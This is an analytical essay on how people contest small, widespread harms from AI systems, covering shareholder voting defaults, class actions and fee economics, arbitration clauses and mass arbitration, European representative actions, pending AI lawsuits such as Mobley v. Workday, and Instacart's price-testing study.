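Proxy advisers reduce the effort of deciding how to vote. Firms such as ISS and Glass Lewis study a ballot once and sell their recommendations to many investors. In the data from 2015 to 2017, shareholder proposals that ISS supported won 36% of all votes on average, and those it opposed won 8%. Among retail investors, most of whom do not buy the advice, the figures were 17% and 14%. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) again found sharp differences in results associated with ISS's recommendations. Some of the gap may arise because ISS recommends what its clients already want,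 in which case the gap overstates how many votes the advice changes. Still, a firm that owns few or no shares can have more influence over a ballot than thousands of shareholders.

### What happens to the votes of people who do nothing

American brokers have long been allowed to vote the shares of customers who send no instructions on routine matters, such as approving the auditor. Brav and colleagues cite work by Kobi Kastiel and Yaron Nili, who found that non-voting rose by ten percentage points when the rules stopped brokers from voting such shares. The customers were equally passive before and after the change.

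Some fund companies now let investors choose how the fund votes their portion of its shares. Investors choose once from a short list of policies, which takes far less time than studying each ballot. In the largest programme, 507,000 investors took part in 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier (Vanguard, 2026). They held $151 billion of the roughly $4 trillion in eligible assets, or just under 4%.

Of the investors who chose a voting policy, only 28% by value picked Vanguard's own. Another 38% chose to follow company boards, 22% chose a policy focused on investors' wealth, and 12% chose one that gives weight to environmental and social issues. But Vanguard's policy is the default, so it also governs the 96% of the money whose owners made no choice, bringing its total to about 97%. If everyone had chosen in the same proportions as the participants, it would have governed 28%. People who go to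 the trouble of choosing are probably more likely to disagree with the default, so its share might be well above 28% if all investors made an informed choice, but it would be surprising if it were 97%.

ExxonMobil's retail voting programme lets investors give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every future meeting, so shares that would have gone unvoted can now support the board's recommendations. Retail investors own nearly 40% of the company but vote only about a quarter of their shares, according to Davis Polk, a law firm that helped design the programme. On 15 September 2025, staff at the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said they would not recommend action against it. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) lists the features the staff relied on, including that investors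 must opt in, get a reminder every year, and can cancel or override the instruction.

Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter 'Self-Interested' Voting Program* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 shareholders, together holding over 3% of Exxon's shares, had joined the company's voting program by March 2026. The New York City Comptroller's Office objected that shareholders could only instruct the program to vote with the board. It proposed adding other options, such as voting against management on every item.

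Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* reports that Exxon responded to worries about passive investors by arguing that people who leave a voting instruction in place are making a choice. The argument has some merit, since these investors did opt in and most retail votes already go to management. But someone who signed up in 2025 has not read the 2030 ballot, and an instruction to oppose the board would be just as easy to leave in place.

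Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026) reports that the New York proposal won only 23.5% of the vote in May 2026. The enrolled shares were too few to decide that result, but they could decide a closer one. Suppose 58% of a company's shares are voted, 32% for a proposal the board opposes and 26% against. The proposal passes with 55% of the votes. If the owners of another 10% had given the board a standing instruction, the votes against would rise to 36% and the proposal would fail with 47%, even though nobody who had studied it had changed their mind.

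Retail shareholders at a company like Exxon leave about 30% of all shares unvoted, so whoever decides what happens to those votes has a lot of power. Inertia can also help the people who bear a loss, as in American class actions that include everyone who does not opt out.

### Votes on AI

Shareholders have begun to vote on how companies use AI. The number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), but support for them has fallen:

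| Year | Average support for AI proposals at the three companies |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 21.4% |
| 2025 | 9.8% |
| 2026 | 7.6% |

The most popular proposal in 2026 asked Amazon how it would meet its climate commitments given the energy that AI and data centres use. It won 18.4% of the vote, down from 20.1% the year before. Similar proposals won about 7% at Alphabet and Meta. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that all three companies recommended voting against these proposals, saying they already publish enough about the climate. A proposal that Alphabet's audit committee should oversee AI won 3.7%.

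Randall reports that average support for all shareholder proposals rose from 24.3% in 2025 to 27.9% in 2026, so the fall in support for AI proposals is not part of a general decline, at least in the last year. But the AI proposals covered different subjects in different years, so their averages do not track one opinion over time.

At Alphabet and Meta, the totals also understate support among ordinary shareholders. Both companies have dual-class shares, some of which carry ten votes each, and the founders hold most of those. The founders own less than 20% of each company by value but control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. A proposal on the risks of improperly using other people's data to train AI won 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta. If the founders voted against it, it had the support of a respectable minority of the remaining votes, at least a quarter at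 each company.

A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31% of the vote. Without the shares that carry ten votes each, support would have been an estimated 96%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Apathy cannot explain the defeat, because the outside shareholders had noticed the problem, agreed about it and voted.

None of these votes measures how the affected public feels. If a company's pricing software overcharges 10 million users by $30, the shareholders receive the $300 million. Voting to stop the practice would cost them money, unless they expected fines or lost customers to cost them more. Some shareholders are also users. One with $5,000 of shares in a $50 billion company would roughly break even, because their part of the gain would be $30, and anyone with a larger holding would come out ahead.

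Proposals may also become harder to put to a vote. Federal Rule 14a-8 requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals on their ballots. For the 2026 season, SEC staff largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals out. Amazon tried to exclude seven that season, and none reached a vote. The year before, it tried to exclude twelve, and four reached the ballot. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would abolish the rule and leave the matter to state law and each company's own documents. Investors who oppose the change are lobbying Congress to stop it, using arguments collected in McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026).

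### Software that reads the ballot

AI could lower the cost of voting, and at least one large institution already uses its own AI to make voting decisions, according to Mondaq's *ISS identifies early trends in 2026 proxy season*. Glass Lewis is phasing out its single standard policy over two years in favour of several perspectives, and ISS has started selling reports without recommendations. Both changes leave clients with more decisions to make themselves, and AI is an obvious way to make them cheaply.

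Even AI is too expensive for one small shareholder. The document that explains a company's ballot might run to 100,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, having a model read it would cost $1, which is 20,000 times the expected gain of 0.005 cents. But if a million shareholders shared one analysis, each would pay 0.0001 cents, and voting would be worthwhile on financial grounds alone, provided the software also cast the votes.

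A shared voting tool would have the same weakness as a proxy adviser or a standing instruction. Whoever chose its default settings would influence a million votes, and few users would check those settings. Experiments with opinionated writing assistants suggest that many users would not notice if the tool leaned towards management. A tool that asked each person a few questions about their priorities and voted accordingly would leave more of the decision with them. There is no good public evidence yet on how retail investors would use such a tool.

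### Users have less than shareholders do

People who use an AI system have no vote on how it treats them, and they have no register through which to contact one another, as shareholders do. Listed companies must publish their accounts, executive pay and vote results, but no comparable rule makes a deployer tell its customers that a pricing model has started charging them $30 more. No fund or adviser acts for users by default. If only 11% of shareholders' accounts vote when a notice arrives and voting takes minutes, a smaller share of users will probably contest a loss they have to discover themselves.

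However, users can escape a harm more easily than shareholders can by leaving. A user who switches to another shopping app stops paying the overcharge with the next order, as long as the other app does not charge it too. A dissatisfied shareholder can sell within seconds, and Brav and colleagues found that people who voted against management were more likely to sell afterwards. But if other investors already know about the bad management, the share price has fallen and the seller still bears the loss. Someone who owns the company through an index fund cannot sell that one company.

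## Class actions, arbitration clauses and mass claims

In the United States, one or a few users of an AI system can sometimes bring a class action on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and the result binds the whole group. Simard's *A View from Within the Fortune 500* gives examples of the losses involved: a company sells a million grills labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contain imported parts, or an insurer rounds hundreds of thousands of premiums up to the next dollar. These are negative-value claims, which are valid but cost more to bring alone than they can recover. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 2004 that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

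### The lawyer's share

The 10 million users in the $30 example lose $300 million a year. A lawyer who sues for all of them usually charges nothing in advance and takes a percentage of any money recovered. Federal courts in the western states start from 25%. *Order Granting 269 Motion for Attorney Fees* (2025), a ruling in a case against Bayer, restates that benchmark. If the lawyer recovers the full $300 million, the fee at that rate is $75 million and each user gets $22.50.

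If the lawsuit costs $3 million, the lawyer profits on average as long as the chance of winning is better than 4%. Even a settlement for a tenth of the loss would bring a fee of $7.5 million. The fee, a selective incentive in Olson's terms, comes out of every user's share, so nobody can free-ride on the lawyer's work.

The lawyer's interests still differ from the users'. Suppose the company has made an offer, and another $1 million of legal work would raise it by $3 million. With a 25% fee, the users would gain $2.25 million, but the lawyer would earn only $750,000 and lose $250,000 on the extra work, so the lawyer does better by accepting the first offer. Judges have to approve settlements partly because of this conflict, but they hear mostly from two sides that both want the deal.

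### Certification, injury and who is in the class

A case becomes a class action only if a judge certifies it. The class must be too large for everyone to join the case individually, its members must share legal or factual questions, and the people who sue must have typical claims and represent the others fairly. When the class wants money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones. *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, counted about 207 certification rulings in the first half of 2025. Plaintiffs won 69% of them, up from 63% in 2024.

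A class of customers who were each overcharged $30 would be fairly easy to certify. If a pricing model charged everyone a different amount, the deployer could argue that each customer's loss needed separate proof. The deployer's own records might defeat that argument, because software that sets millions of prices may also be able to calculate what each customer would have paid without the markup. Claims over bad chatbot advice are harder to certify, since the loss depends on what each person asked and whether they acted on the answer.

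Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had used crude name-matching software to flag 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them recover damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to any business during the period in the case, so the court held that they had no right to sue. A $30 overcharge would easily count as a concrete injury, but a user whose opinions shifted after writing with a biased assistant would have much more trouble showing one.

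In most American class actions for money, everyone who fits the class definition is included unless they opt out. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a study of 149 settlements, found that 0.01% of the people who received a notice opted out. At that rate, 1,000 of the 10 million users would opt out.

Under an opt-in rule, the same inertia would help the deployer. The average claims rate in the FTC's sample, weighted by the number of people notified, was 4%. If users joined a lawsuit at that rate, the class would shrink to 400,000 people with losses of $12 million. A 25% fee would be $3 million, which would only just cover the cost of the case even if the lawyer were certain to win.

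### How many people get paid

When a company has no reliable record of who lost what, class members usually have to file a claim form after a settlement. The median claims rate in the FTC study was 9%, but it was lower in the largest settlements, which is why the weighted average was 4%. Rates also varied with the type of notice:

| Main type of notice | Claims rate |
|---|---|
| Mailed packet, usually with a claim form | 10–16% |
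| Postcard | 6–7% |
| Email | 2–3% |

Each range runs between the weighted average and the median. Postcards with a detachable claim form did about as well as packets. The comparison doesn't prove that paper works better, because companies that send packets may know their customers better or have caused them more harm. But the low rate for email is a problem for users of AI products, since an email address is often the only contact detail a deployer has.

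The FTC found no significant relationship between the typical payment and the claims rate, whereas rational apathy would lead people to claim more often when more money is available. Confusion seems to be part of the explanation. In a separate online experiment, only 38% of people who saw a settlement email in an inbox understood what it was, and 41% of those who opened one understood what to do next. Settlements whose notices prominently mentioned money in plain English had higher claims rates.

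Other studies support this. The FTC cites a median of 8% across 105 settlements that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) examined in 2015. The law firm Jones Day, which defends companies, found a median of 3.4% in 40 consumer-fraud settlements approved between 2010 and 2018. Its white paper is attached to *Sb 20-080, Consumer Protection Act Damages* (Gagliardi), a business group's submission to Colorado legislators.

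Claims rates are much higher in some cases. Edelson and Hausmann report a rate of 22% in a $650 million settlement with Facebook over its use of facial recognition to tag people in photographs. They contrast it with a $90 million settlement over tracking, where lawyers expected a rate of under 5%. The tracking settlement came to 75 cents each, before fees, for about 120 million class members. Edelson and Hausmann had a reason to advertise the facial recognition case, because Edelson's firm represented the class. Investors also claim more reliably than shoppers. Yavorsky, Gemayel and Nguyen (2026), in *Approved Claims Rates in Securities Class Actions*, looked at more than 350 settlements and found that approved claims covered a median of 44% of estimated losses. The 44% is a share of money rather than people, and large institutions with staff to file claims hold much of that money.

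Fraud makes recent claims counts less trustworthy. Digital Disbursements' *Digital Payments in Class Actions and Mass Torts* (2025) reports that claims with strong signs of fraud rose from about 420,000 in 2021 to 81 million in 2023, then fell to 48 million in 2024. The company sells fraud screening, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But any software that helps real users claim their $22.50 will also help criminals file claims for users who do not exist.

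### Who gains when few people claim

Many settlements are "claims-made": the company pays only those who file a claim and keeps the rest. *Claims-Made Class Action Settlements* explains that lawyers on both sides like them because the stated value can be far larger than what the company ends up paying, and courts have often based the class lawyers' fee on the stated value.

The effect on the $30 example is large. Suppose the deployer agrees to a settlement worth $300 million on paper, with a $75 million fee, and keeps any money that does not reach a user:

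| Method of payment | Users paid | Total paid to users | Deployer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim form, 4% file | 400,000 | $9 million | $84 million |
| Cheques to everyone, 55% cash them | 5.5 million | $124 million | $199 million |
| Automatic credit to every account | 10 million | $225 million | $300 million |

The 55% cashing rate for cheques sent without a claims process comes from Digital Disbursements, which draws on FTC data. If users must instead submit a claim form, the lawyers receive eight times as much as all the users combined, and the deployer keeps $216 million of its $300 million gain.

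Critics of class actions have evidence that this happens in real settlements. In ten claims-made settlements where Jones Day could trace the money, class members received 23% of it on average. In eight others, the lawyers received an average of $491,717 and the class members received no money, only a promise that the company would change something. Jones Day suggests that few people claim because few people suffered much harm. That may be true of some cases about misleading potato chip labels, but it explains less when most people do not understand the notice.

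Paying people automatically avoids much of the problem. *An Empirical Look at Compensation in Consumer Class Actions* examined 15 settlements over bank overdraft fees. According to Jones Day's summary, participation ranged from 1% to 70% of the class, and the highest rates were in cases where the banks paid people without asking them to file claims. Most AI subscription services also have an account and a payment method on file for each customer, so they could do the same.

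Courts have started to look more closely at how much settlement money reaches class members. A 2018 change to the federal rules required judges to consider how effectively a settlement would pay people. *Preliminary Report on Class-Action Distributions in the Northern District of California* (Dodson, Walker and Prince, 2023) describes how the federal court that covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley began requiring lawyers to report afterwards what class members had received.

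### Does the threat of a lawsuit change behaviour?

Supporters of class actions reply that deterrence matters more than paying victims. If the deployer expects to lose the whole $300 million, it has no reason to add the overcharge, even if every dollar goes to lawyers and charities. *Compensation's Role in Deterrence* (2016) compares a settlement by the drinks company Naked Juice, which gave much of the money to buyers, to a Facebook settlement that gave class members none. The two can deter equally well. But this argument does not justify the claim-form settlement in the table, because the deployer kept most of its gain.

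Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?*, argues that class actions deter misconduct. An endowment linked to the American trial lawyers' association funded the paper. Nearly a quarter of the federal settlements in his earlier study required the company to change its conduct. For example, several banks agreed to stop processing customers' card payments in the order that produced the most overdraft fees.

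It is harder to show that lawsuits deter other companies. Fitzpatrick's oldest evidence is a 1981 study of white bread, which compared the markup on a loaf with the budget of the government's antitrust enforcers between 1965 and 1976. Larger budgets had no effect on markups until 1972, when companies also began to face the threat of class actions. Settlements in those cases were almost ten times as large as government fines. The economists concluded that bakers feared the private suits. However, markups are only a rough sign of price fixing, and much else changed in the 1970s.

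The other studies concern companies that mislead investors. Two of them found that foreign companies protected from American securities class actions by a 2010 Supreme Court decision told shareholders less afterwards. This is better evidence than the bread study because the decision changed the risk of a lawsuit for some companies and not others. A study comparing Canada with the United States found the opposite of what deterrence predicts, but the countries differ in many other ways.

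Class actions can deter a company only if it sees the lawsuit coming. Simard sent a questionnaire to the top lawyer at every Fortune 500 company and received 49 replies. Of the 20 who answered a question about suits with novel legal theories or unproven facts, 15 rated their ability to anticipate such suits as low. Fitzpatrick points out that the other five rated it moderate or high, and that companies foresaw more familiar cases far better. Most legal claims about AI behaviour are still novel, so existing class actions probably deter harmful AI behaviour less than they deter price fixing.

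Bad publicity from a lawsuit adds to the deployer's costs. *Competition and Reputational Costs* (2024) compared shops whose owners had been sued with others in the same industry and postcode, and found that monthly visits fell by about 4% after a class action was filed. If the deployer in the example earned $150 a year from each user, a 4% fall would cost it $60 million a year, only a fifth of what the overcharge brings in.

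### Arbitration clauses

Many companies prevent class actions through their terms of use. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class waiver requires each customer to bring a claim alone. The leading case, *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), began when AT&T advertised a free phone but charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax. California's courts had a rule against enforcing class waivers in many small consumer disputes, but the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode it.

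AT&T's clause was unusually generous. The company paid the costs of any claim that was not frivolous, and customers who won more than its last settlement offer would get at least $7,500 and double their lawyer's fees. A lower court thought the Concepcions would do better under it than in a class action, and they might well have, because AT&T could avoid the $7,500 by offering a customer who complained $30.22 straight away. But a customer who never noticed the charge would get no offer, and AT&T could go on charging everyone else.

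Two years later, *American Express v. Italian Colors* removed another way around class-action waivers. Some restaurants and shops argued that they would need an expert report costing hundreds of thousands of dollars to prove claims worth at most about $38,500 each. The Supreme Court held that the law gave them a right to pursue their claims but did not guarantee that doing so would be worth the expense.

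Parasharami, a lawyer who defends companies, made the business case for such clauses to the US Senate, arguing that individual arbitration can be quicker and simpler than court and that companies help to pay for it. Parasharami added that companies would stop helping to pay if they also had to pay to defend class actions, and that most class members get little from class actions.

The CFPB's *Arbitration Study* (2015) found that in six consumer-finance markets, including credit cards and payday loans, consumers filed only about 25 arbitration claims a year for $1,000 or less. By contrast, class settlements over five years paid at least 34 million people $1.1 billion, or about $32 each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to arbitration, because a company may refund a customer who complains before any claim is filed. But among surveyed credit-card holders whose contracts had arbitration clauses,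 fewer than 7% realised that they could not sue in court.

The Spotify playlist case concerns how these rules apply to a personalised recommendation system. Genevieve Capolongo's complaint, *Capolongo v. Spotify* (2025), alleges that hidden commercial deals influence recommendations that Spotify sells as personal. She wanted to sue on behalf of subscribers across the country, but in April 2026 a federal judge in New York sent her to individual arbitration (Koeltl, 2026). She had clicked through a sign-up screen that linked to the terms and kept using the service after notices of later versions. She could have rejected changes to the arbitration clause by email within 30 days, but did not.

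Capolongo estimated her losses at $5 to $21 and put the arbitration filing fee at $215. Koeltl answered that the court charged more, $405, and that the arbitrator could make the loser pay. He wrote in a footnote that her "real complaint" was that so small a sum gave her too little reason to sue, which was an objection to *Italian Colors*. The ruling did not decide whether Spotify had misled anyone.

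Spotify's terms also bar an arbitrator from granting relief that benefits anyone but the two parties. So a subscriber who spends $215 and wins can recover a few dollars and perhaps the fee, but the recommendations stay the same for everyone else.

### The AI companies' own terms

The main AI companies differ on whether consumers must arbitrate disputes. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers required individual arbitration and barred class actions, though new users had 30 days to opt out of arbitration. Microsoft's terms, which cover its Copilot assistant, had similar restrictions. Anthropic's consumer terms and Google's general terms had no arbitration clause. Anthropic's sent disputes to courts in San Francisco, and Google's sent them to courts in Santa Clara County.

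These terms govern only part of what AI systems do. If a shop uses a model to set its prices, the shop's terms determine whether customers can sue it as a class. People who never agreed to any terms, such as drivers who pay at a petrol pump, can generally still bring a class action. They may also be the hardest to notify, because the company may not know who they are.

### Mass arbitration

Lawyers have turned individual arbitration against the companies that require it by signing up thousands of customers and filing a separate claim for each. Companies often agree to pay most of the arbitration fees, which can far exceed the sums in dispute.

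In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with about 5,000 couriers, which meant fees of about $9.5 million, or $1,900 per courier. If 5,000 users from the $30 example brought claims, the claims would be worth $150,000 in total, and opening the cases at the same fee would cost the deployer 63 times as much. The deployer would save money by paying each user $500 to settle.

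More than 75,000 users of Amazon's Alexa voice assistant filed arbitration claims alleging that it had recorded them without permission. Amazon removed the arbitration clause from its terms in 2021, which made class actions possible again.

Mass arbitration has weaknesses too. A company faces the same fees whether the claims are good or bad, so it may pay to settle claims it would have defeated. Mass arbitration is also opt-in, so lawyers must find people and persuade them to sign up, and any settlement usually pays only those who did. If 75,000 of the 10 million users signed up and got their money back, the other 99% would get nothing unless the company changed its behaviour.

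Companies have responded to mass claims by rewriting their terms. OpenAI's 2025 terms grouped similar claims into batches of up to 50 when the same lawyers filed at least 25 of them, and each batch had one arbitrator and one set of fees. If the fee were $1,900, batching 5,000 claims would cut total fees from $9.5 million to $190,000. Batching can also help users, since one hearing covers up to 50 people, but it removes most of the pressure on companies to settle.

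Spotify changed its terms again in September 2026, according to *Terms of Use* (2026) by toolongdidntread, a website that tracks such changes. The company can now move a mass claim from arbitration to court if mediation fails, and it has extended its class waiver to court cases. These terms are designed to let Spotify leave arbitration without the risk of class actions, which Amazon had to accept when it did so.

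Judges have set some limits on how companies use arbitration. In 2024 a federal appeals court refused to enforce Live Nation's mass-arbitration procedure, which it found unfair to ticket buyers. Other rulings have favoured companies. Inside Class Actions' *No Pay, No Problem* (2022) describes a decision that let the exercise company Peloton insist on arbitration even though it had defaulted in an earlier, unrelated arbitration.

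### Opt-in and opt-out in Europe

European law has been more cautious about letting someone sue on behalf of people who have not asked to be represented. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued for more than 4 million iPhone users in England and Wales, alleging that Google had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's browser to track them. He proposed the same sum for each user, perhaps £750, which could have totalled £3 billion. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim because the data protection law required proof of damage to each person, and collecting that proof from millions would have defeated the purpose of suing for them jointly.

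Competition law is an exception, because a specialist British tribunal can allow opt-out claims. In October 2025 it found that Apple had overcharged about 36 million App Store users, with damages of up to £1.5 billion, or about £42 each. But people do not always receive the money from a successful claim. One train company agreed to a settlement of up to £25 million over fares, and passengers claimed only about £216,000.

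The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved bodies such as consumer groups sue on consumers' behalf. Each country decides whether its own residents must opt in to a claim for compensation, but residents of other countries must always opt in. That requirement makes it difficult to recover $30 each for users across the EU.

Orders to stop a practice are easier to get because the approved body needs no permission from individual consumers and does not have to prove that any of them lost money. It can therefore act for people who have not noticed a loss, which is not possible with claim forms or mass arbitration. The directive also covers breaches of the AI Act. But European consumer groups have much less reason to take the risk than an American lawyer who might earn $75 million, because the loser usually pays the winner's costs and many countries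 limit outside funding.

### Current cases about AI

*Mobley v. Workday* is an example of an opt-in case in which people cannot see what the software did to them. Derek Mobley and four others allege that Workday's AI screening tools discriminate against older job applicants, and that employers using the tools almost always rejected the five without an interview. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. Workday had said its software was involved in rejecting 1.1 billion applications over the relevant period.

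Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. They could not be expected to know whether AI had screened them, so under the notice plan they only had to say whether they were over 40 and had applied through Workday. An administrator would check which employers used the AI features. Those employers would learn the name of anyone who joined, which could deter people still looking for work.

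Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) covers the case up to July. The judge questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers were adequate, saying they appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel". In June she ruled that attorney-client privilege allowed Workday to keep its bias-testing data secret. She then refused to dismiss the claims under California law, and on 6 July she refused to let Workday make an early appeal on the age claims. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

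The case has also continued despite losing some of its official support. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had earlier backed Mobley. An April 2025 executive order then told the agency to stop relying on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Private plaintiffs can still use that theory.

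The suit over naviHealth's care-prediction tool is a proposed class action against UnitedHealth, which owns the company. Families allege that the insurer used the tool in place of doctors' judgement to cut off nursing care, knowing that few patients would appeal. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, both about whether UnitedHealth had kept its contracts with patients. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's appeals process before suing. Otherwise, the low rate of appeals would also have protected the insurer in court.

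The fuel-pricing case is closest to the $30 example. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports that drivers sued operators including Walmart, BP, Marathon and 7-Eleven in June 2026. They allege that software from Kalibrate used the operators' confidential data to raise petrol prices by up to 22 cents a gallon. A driver who buys 500 gallons a year would lose at most $110, but according to the complaint, each extra cent costs Californian drivers an estimated $134 million a year in total. The case is one of the first under a new state law against shared pricing algorithms. California antitrust law also triples damages, which makes the case more attractive to lawyers. No court has found the operators liable.

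Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The claimed loss is that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs acknowledge in their complaint that the products do not yet show this slowdown, which may make a concrete injury hard to prove. As of early October, no judge had certified a class, and the first case conference was set for 23 December 2026. OpenAI may also be able to invoke its arbitration clause.

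The slowdown suit differs from the others because combining claims gives more power to a group whose interests may differ from everyone else's. The class lawyer represents subscribers, who may want better models as soon as possible. The affected public also includes people who would be safer if development slowed, and they have no lawyer in the case.

Authors did much better against Anthropic, which agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The deal covered about 480,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each before fees. Copyright law made such a large sum possible because it allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work without proof of what the owner lost. The settlement covered only registered works, so the search for owners could start from a list.

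Legislators could set minimum damages for hidden overcharges too. But at $750 each, the 10 million users in the example could claim $7.5 billion for a loss of $300 million. Few companies would risk a trial with that much at stake, even if they had done nothing wrong.

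## Case studies of AI behaviour that was contested

People also challenge AI systems outside the courts, through complaints, protests, press campaigns and letters to regulators. Pi and colleagues studied both these challenges and lawsuits. They searched a public database of AI incidents, two academic collections and the news, and found 87 candidate cases. They kept 43 in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation.

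The challengers were of four kinds: affected individuals, public-interest groups, groups of workers or professionals, and regulators. The organisations they challenged usually pushed back, in one or more of six ways:

- They denied responsibility. When a chatbot misled an Air Canada customer about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity".
- They denied the harm or played it down. An executive at NEDA, an American eating-disorder charity, accused a user who complained about its chatbot of making the story up.
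- They tried to close off the forum. Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a company based in New York.
- They defended the system. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the algorithm that set British A-level grades "robust".
- They kept the evidence secret. Idaho claimed that its formula for setting Medicaid budgets was a trade secret.
- They conceded a little, or delayed. Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the algorithm that had cut other people's home care.

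Arkansas's tactic would suit a deployer accused of a $30 overcharge, since refunding the few people who complain costs almost nothing.

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that affected how a challenge turned out: whether people could point to a tangible harm and say who caused it, whether the challengers formed a visible coalition, how much the organisation stood to lose by giving in, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how the challengers framed the problem. Strength in one did not make up for weakness in another. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Idaho over its formula in 2012 and won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace it. In March 2025 a court found the state's health department in contempt for delays in carrying out the settlement.

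### Do diffuse harms fare worse?

Pi and colleagues found that diffuse or cumulative harms, spread across several organisations, appear harder to contest. Their example is the Workday lawsuit, in which the alleged discrimination was spread over thousands of applicants and many employers, and Workday said the employers made the decisions. One unfinished lawsuit is weak evidence, though, and losing the chance of a job is not a small harm.

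Another of the 43 cases involves a harm closer to a small loss. Shannon Carpenter sued McDonald's without any organisation's support, alleging that its drive-through AI had collected customers' biometric data without their consent. Pi and colleagues record no real change after two years. None of the 43 cases concerns the prices shops charge.

A collection of contested cases cannot show how often harms go uncontested. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 diffuse harms and people contest 1% of them. Researchers who look for challenges will find ten, the same number they would find if there were only 20 such harms and people contested half. The ten cases would look much the same in both situations, although 990 harms went uncontested in the first and only ten in the second.

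The sample could make diffuse harms look easier to contest than they are, because a diffuse harm probably needs unusually good evidence or an unusually determined challenger to appear in the news. Even among these 43 visible challenges, 16 were still going on in 2026.

### Instacart's price tests

The American grocery-delivery company Instacart ran price tests that are much closer to the $30 example. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Instacart paid $59 million in 2022 for Eversight, which made pricing software. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that Instacart offered shops a testing service from 2023. Customers who ordered the same item from the same shop at the same time could see different prices, which helped the shop find out how much people would pay.

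Instacart pitched the service to retailers on its website, claiming that the software could raise grocery sales by 1 to 3%. It came close to defining a diffuse harm when it wrote that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment", and that the price changes were negligible for any one shopper but added up to valuable data across many stores.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) quotes the passages. Groundwork, an economic think tank, ran the study with the consumer group Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025 they held five tests at Safeway and Target stores in four cities. In most of the tests, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, put the same 18 to 20 items in their Instacart baskets at the same time, and took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. The analysis uses data from 193 of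 the 437 people who sent it in, because many submissions were incomplete or had the wrong products.

About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Whole baskets varied less, by about 7%, partly because some shoppers with a low total still had the highest price for a particular item.

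How much anyone lost depends on which price counts as the normal one. At a Safeway in Seattle, shoppers saw these prices for a box of crackers:

| Price | Share of shoppers |
|---|---|
| $3.99 | 8% |
| $4.31 | 8% |
| $4.69 | 22% |
| $4.89 | 62% |

Most people overpaid by 90 cents compared with the lowest price, or by 16 cents compared with the average of about $4.73. If $4.89 was the shop's usual price, nobody overpaid and 38% got a discount. Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the standard price. Gardner and Gedye (2026), who presented the study to a United Nations working group, countered with the finding that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. Both statements could be true at this store. The 92% figure also comes from Seattle alone. At a Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart.

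The most widely quoted figure, $1,200 a year, should be read with similar care. Instacart estimates that four adults spend $17,424 a year on groceries, and 7% of that is about $1,220. A household would lose this much only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart at stores that were running tests, and always saw the highest total while another household always saw the lowest. The study recorded each volunteer's prices only once, so it cannot show whether the same people kept getting the high prices. If Instacart assigned prices at random for each order, most of the difference between households would average out over a year.

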